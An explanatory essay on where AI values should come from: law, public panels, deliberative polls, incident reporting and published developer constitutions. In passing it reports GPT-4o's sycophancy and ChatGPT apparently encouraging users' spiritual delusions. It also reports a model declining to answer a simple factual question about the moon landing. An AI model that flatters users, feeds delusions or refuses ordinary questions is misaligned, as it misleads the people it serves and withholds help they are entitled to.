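If bargaining in a legislature reflects how much people care, a developer might take an AI's values from the resulting laws instead of from raters. John Nay, a researcher at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, proposes this in *Law Informs Code* (2023). In his view, legislatures and courts have the authority to combine a society's preferences, while the usual sources of values for AI (surveys, people who label situations as ethical or unethical, and developers' beliefs) do not. He therefore calls law the "most legitimate" source of societal values available to a computer.

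Legislators can't foresee every case, so the law supplements specific rules with broad standards and methods for applying them to new situations. One such standard is fiduciary duty, the obligation of someone such as a financial adviser or trustee to act in another person's interests. Nay wants AI models to learn the rules, standards and methods from legal texts and legal experts. He sees a practical advantage in this, because courts can make final rulings on what the law requires. No one has the authority to settle what InstructGPT's labellers should have meant by "harmless".

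Nay concedes that law partly reflects "historically contingent political power" and isn't a perfect summary of what citizens want. The US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, for example, required people in free states to help capture those who had escaped from slavery, and the people it harmed most had no vote. A model that took its values from the law then would have learned to help the captors. Nay says that law provides legitimate values "if properly parsed", but deciding which laws to leave out as unjust requires values from outside the law. His best answer is that citizens can change a bad law, and would have more reason to do so if powerful AI systems learned from it. They have no comparable way to change a company's instructions to its raters.

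Critics also object that the law doesn't cover most of what an assistant does. Flattering a friend, giving tactless advice and writing a dull poem are all legal. Legal standards can fill part of the gap. An assistant held to something like a fiduciary duty shouldn't praise a ruinous business plan, even if the user enjoys praise. But the duty wouldn't settle whether to criticise the plan gently or bluntly, and developers still use human preferences for questions of that kind.

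Laws also differ between countries. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in Germany, but the US Constitution generally protects it. Nay deals mainly with American law and acknowledges this as a limitation. A company could apply local law in each country, but the laws of a country without free elections would lack the democratic approval on which Nay's argument rests.

The objections to votes and markets also apply to statutes and court decisions. Legislatures are subject to Arrow's theorem and Riker's doubts about voting, and legislators make bargains that can hurt people outside the deal. If Sunstein is right that laws shape what people want, the public may come to approve of a law because it exists. A court's decision can depend on whether its judges voted issue by issue or on the final result. These problems don't make statutes worse evidence of public values than the choices of a few dozen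 contractors, and citizens had some part in choosing the people who wrote the statutes. But most of the situations an assistant handles have never reached a court. Nay would turn to legal experts for these, and the developer would again have to decide whom to hire, what to ask them and what to do when they disagree.

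## What would give the public a legitimate say?

A developer that would rather ask the public than legal experts has to decide who counts as the public. *Who is the public?* (Jessica Dai, 2026) considers three possibilities: a product's users, people recruited for a study or poll, and anyone who chooses to report a problem. A fourth is everyone the product affects, including people who don't use it.

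The choice matters most when the users and the people affected are different people. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) mentions AI tools that listen to medical appointments and write the doctor's notes.

| Who counts as the public | Who gets a say about the note-taking tool | Who is likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Doctors and nurses | Patients whose records contain its mistakes |
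| A sample of residents | Local adults, most of whom have never come across the tool | People with rare conditions, because a sample includes so few of them |
| Everyone affected | Staff, patients and perhaps their families | Patients who don't know that their doctor uses it |
| Whoever reports a problem | People who spot a mistake and know where to send it | Patients who never read their notes |

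The answers also depend on who is asked. Dai describes poll results in which AI experts and Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. Anthropic asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, and many wanted more time for life outside work, according to its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). A survey of users, however large, leaves out people who dislike AI too much to use it.

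Recruited samples have a different weakness. Dai notes that academic studies on Prolific, which supplied PRISM's participants, typically pay up to $10 an hour. That is below the minimum wage in 30 US states. Researchers at a workshop she ran in August 2026 weren't sure how the low pay affects who takes part.

Some people want a say for reasons unrelated to using a chatbot. Daly's *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (2026) includes among them residents near a proposed data centre and teachers deciding whether a tool belongs in class. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (2026) uses public engagement in drug development as a model for representing people about whom AI systems make decisions.

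### Choosing a jury in software

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the person building a system choose whose judgement counts. Software that detects toxic comments normally learns the majority's label for each comment. The paper's version learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment. The builder then chooses the make-up of an imaginary jury, for instance six men and six women divided evenly among four ethnic groups. The software repeatedly draws juries of annotators who fit that description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and takes the median of those averages. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

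Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries. The moderators gave non-White people 2.9 times as much representation as they had in a standard dataset, and non-binary people 31.5 times as much. These juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments.

That is good evidence that the make-up of a jury matters, but it doesn't establish that the new verdicts were fairer. No juror heard a case or talked to another juror, and the moderators held all the power. A moderator could just as easily have filled every seat with people who find nothing offensive. Gordon and colleagues say the method represents progress "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor". The method's main advantage is that a builder has to state whose judgement the software follows, so other people can object.

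### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked Americans to propose principles for a model. They recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They left out people unfamiliar with generative AI because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data.

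Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes a process that invited people to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements. The researchers first gave them 21 example statements, seven based on Anthropic's own constitution. Participants then contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training on principles couldn't fulfil, which left 275 statements.

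To choose among these, the researchers used voting patterns to sort participants into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. They then scored each statement:

group-aware consensus = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

If 90% of the larger group and half of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 76% of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.45 (0.9 × 0.5). The cut-off was about 0.72, so a statement needed support from at least 72% of each group, or 85% of each if both supported it equally. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, but that is only loosely true, because either group could block a statement that most participants liked.

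This protects minorities from principles they reject, but it doesn't help them obtain the ones they need. If everyone in the smaller group wants a rule and only 40% of the larger group accepts it, the rule scores 0.4 and fails. It also doesn't protect a minority too small to form its own opinion group. If disabled people make up 5% of each group and all of them oppose a statement that everyone else supports, the statement still scores about 0.9.

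About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people, and more often described good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. Their comparison is the cleanest test so far of what public input can change.

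The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than the other model on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and the reduction for disability was among the larger ones. The two models did equally well at mathematics and language, and people who tried both found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it was real, while the other declined to answer.

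The public's model also matched Americans' political opinions less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it refused to take sides more often. If people ask for an impartial model, its answers may resemble their own opinions less, so comparing its answers with opinion polls is a poor test of whether a developer has followed the public's wishes.

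Both models also learned helpfulness from the same human feedback, so participants had no influence over that part of training. The researchers left each model to settle conflicts between principles. Anthropic reported adding one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its commercial Claude 3 models.

### OpenAI's public input on its Model Spec

OpenAI's published Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI consulted about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the US. All could read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language.

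Participants didn't read the Spec. Each person ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. OpenAI had three of the answers written to represent different opinions, which was sensible because a model's ordinary answers tend to be alike. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec.

People agreed with this model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate support for the Spec, because some of the agreement could come from OpenAI's earlier training of the ranking model on data related to human preferences.

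OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. A model looked for patterns and tested new wording, and a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals. Only the researcher inferred that participants would want models to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. Company reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. Proposals to change the Spec's highest-level rules were less likely to be adopted.

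The exercise changed the text of the Spec, but OpenAI didn't report measuring whether the new text changed how its models behave. It also didn't ask participants whether the proposals matched what they meant. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* suggests standards for institutions that use AI to summarise public comments. A summary should be faithful, preserve disagreement, be traceable to the original comments, be open to challenge by the people it represents, and have a clear link to decisions. OpenAI did fairly well on traceability because it published the data. It did badly on letting participants challenge its summary, and it focused on preferences they shared, leaving their disagreements for later research.

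### Random selection and deliberation

Participants in both exercises gave their views without discussing them face to face or hearing from experts. Deliberative polling adds both steps, though it costs far more per person than collecting thumbs-up ratings. Organisers recruit a representative sample, ideally by random selection, so that everyone has a similar chance of taking part and nobody can volunteer to push a cause. They survey the participants, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. According to *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, the aim is to get considered answers rather than knee-jerk reactions.

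Random selection alone does not make the group representative, because people who are busy or uninterested in AI can decline. Weighting helps only if the people who accept resemble those who decline.

Stanford's lab has run several such polls on AI. *Science and Technology*, from Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law, describes one organised with Meta, in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US gave their views on chatbots before and after deliberating. In another poll, in November 2025, 503 people in the US and India considered AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part, and outside organisations checked the briefing material for balance.

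*People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that participants in the November forum favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. In discussion, they were open to the riskier uses if agents had safeguards, such as asking for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing.

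Comparing two answers probably wouldn't have revealed the condition about approval. A rater who rejects an agent that transfers money without asking can't add that she would accept it if it checked with her first. Deliberation may be useful even when it changes few minds, because it lets people explain what would change their answer.

The announcement doesn't give the size of any change in opinion, and a before-and-after comparison can be misleading. Suppose support for medical agents rises from 40% to 55% among participants, but also rises from 40% to 46% among similar people who didn't deliberate, perhaps because of the news. Deliberation then accounts for about 9 of the 15 points. The lab used such control groups in October 2025 for a poll on Colorado's AI law, described in *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The poll had 202 participants from across the US and 52 from Colorado.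 Even a random sample of 52 people has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the poll could detect only large shifts in Colorado.

Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists the November forum's findings and calls public consultation an important step, but names no product that Meta changed as a result. Stanford planned another forum for 2026, with more companies.

Other exercises in 2026 have been broader or more selective. The Collective Intelligence Project surveyed 1,041 people in 64 countries about AI wealth and 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI and democracy. Both surveys averaged about 16 people per country, which is enough for a rough picture of world opinion but too few to distinguish Kenyans' views from Ghanaians'. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists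 from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Invited thinkers can supply arguments that a random sample might miss, but they can't claim to represent the public, or even everyone who shares their faith.

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI agents deliberate on people's behalf, which would let far more people take part. But the agents would have to represent their users accurately. Models imitated the Korean public poorly in surveys, though an agent that knows its user might do better. People who send an agent would also miss the discussion that is supposed to make their views more considered.

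### Reports from people who notice a problem

Panels usually meet before a company makes a decision. Dai and colleagues argue that the public also needs a way to object afterwards. They compare this to the consent of the governed, which citizens can later withdraw. They propose a system that collects reports about a particular AI product, looks for patterns in them and has a planned response for when one appears.

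Dai and colleagues' main model is VAERS, the US system for reporting possible side effects of vaccines. A single report proves little, but officials investigate when a particular problem appears more often than expected. Reports helped show that the heart inflammation linked to Covid vaccines was mainly a risk for younger men. By contrast, the US consumer finance regulator passes each complaint to the bank concerned and requires a response. Dai and colleagues know of no case in which the regulator's complaint database as a whole led to enforcement or legislation, although academics have found worrying patterns in it.

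Social media worked as a crude reporting system for GPT-4o's sycophancy, partly because the flattery was funny and easy to share. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives whose spiritual delusions ChatGPT seemed to encourage, but OpenAI made no comparable public response to those posts. Dai and colleagues suggest that the individual stories on Reddit were less effective at showing a pattern, though they acknowledge that the problem was also harder to fix than one bad update.

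A formal system could accept reports from users' relatives, who have no way to rate responses. The people who report would be self-selected, as users who vote are, so a company shouldn't treat the number of reports as a measure of public opinion. Reports are better for finding problems that nobody thought to ask about.

It also matters who runs the reporting system. A developer can fix its own model quickly but can also ignore the reports. An outside body can't change the model, but it can press the developer through publicity or the courts. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, collected users' reports of YouTube recommendations they regretted. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm. Fairfare, which gathers pay data from ride-share drivers, helped drivers organise and influenced legislation.

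### Does taking part make the result legitimate?

Whoever writes the questions has a lot of power over the answers. OpenAI chose the prompts, Anthropic's researchers and their partners chose the first statements, and the companies in the November forum had an interest in how people saw AI agents. Coyne, who argues that a representative group of raters could act as a "mini-legislature", replies that organisations can create bodies with authority over them, as governments do when they set up independent agencies. But a law usually protects such an agency, whereas a company can dissolve its panel after an unwelcome verdict. The comparison would be closer if an outside body ran the panel and participants could add their own questions.

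A developer may also consult the public and then not act on what it hears. Gordon (2026), in *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust*, draws on nearly two decades of helping American local governments consult residents. In his experience, officials gain politically from holding a meeting but have little reason to use what they learn. If elected officials have little reason to act on public input, companies have even less.

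Dai and colleagues use the Democracy Levels scale to describe how far a process binds a developer. At level 0, public input has no effect. At level 1, the developer considers it but doesn't have to act on it. At level 2, the result triggers a default response. OpenAI's exercise fits level 1. To reach level 2, a developer could promise to adopt any change that two-thirds of a panel supports, unless the change would break the law or a published safety rule, and to publish its reasons for every refusal. Outsiders couldn't force the company to comply, but they could use those reasons to check whether it rejects only the proposals that would cost it money.

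Legitimacy also depends on who authorised the participants. No one elected the 1,002 Americans who helped write Anthropic's experimental constitution, and no one can vote them out. Defenders of random selection answer that, like jury selection, it gives everyone a fair chance of serving. That is a reason to prefer a random panel to a company's employees, but jurors also get their authority from the law. A company's promise to adopt a panel's decisions can bind the company, but it doesn't oblige anyone else to accept them.

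Minorities may have particular reason not to accept a panel's majority vote. Coyne points out that losing a vote is easier to accept when there are many votes on different subjects, because people who lose one may win another. This doesn't help a group that loses every time. A developer could set limits that no panel may override, for instance that its assistant must remain usable by blind people. Someone has to choose these limits too, and the law would provide only some of them.

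Americans voted on principles for a company whose models have users in at least 159 countries. OpenAI's sample was more international, but someone in Kenya who reads only Swahili couldn't take part. Separate panels could set different defaults for different countries on questions of manners or local custom. That wouldn't work for rules about, say, helping to make a biological weapon, because the harm could cross borders.

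### The case for developers owning their choices

A developer could instead decide for itself, publish its decisions and answer for them. Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Claude's constitution but was speaking for himself, makes part of this case in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026). He argues that a published constitution lets the public see what a company is trying to make its model do, criticise it, and tell intended behaviour from mistakes. Users can then choose between models with different values, provided there are enough different models.

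This avoids a danger Coyne identified, that a company could blame a panel for decisions the company controlled. If a constitution is the "final authority" on Anthropic's vision for Claude, as Anthropic describes it, readers know who is responsible for what it requires. A small group of writers can also make the principles consistent, whereas Huang and colleagues' participants voted on each statement separately and left conflicts between statements unresolved.

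Publication alone doesn't make a company accountable, so supporters of this view also rely on law and competition. In 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for binding rules modelled on aircraft regulation, with required technical testing of the most advanced models. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would require developers to use external evaluators, disclose risks and incidents, and be accountable to government. But these proposals concern catastrophic risks, so they would do little for a user who thinks Claude is too cautious about politics or too quick to praise her work.

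Competition could help a user, since she can switch to another assistant. It does less for people who never chose the product. A patient can't cancel her doctor's subscription to a note-taking tool, and a resident near a data centre can't reduce its noise by using a different chatbot. Daly makes a related point that users may have considerable freedom to choose among the options on a screen but no influence over what those options are. She cites a Stanford finding that industry produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025.

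How openly a company takes responsibility also depends on how much it publishes. Carlsmith acknowledges that Claude's constitution covers Anthropic's main production models but not necessarily others, such as research models. Readers also can't learn from a constitution who the raters were or how much weight their choices received, so they can't trace the source of behaviour that it doesn't mention.
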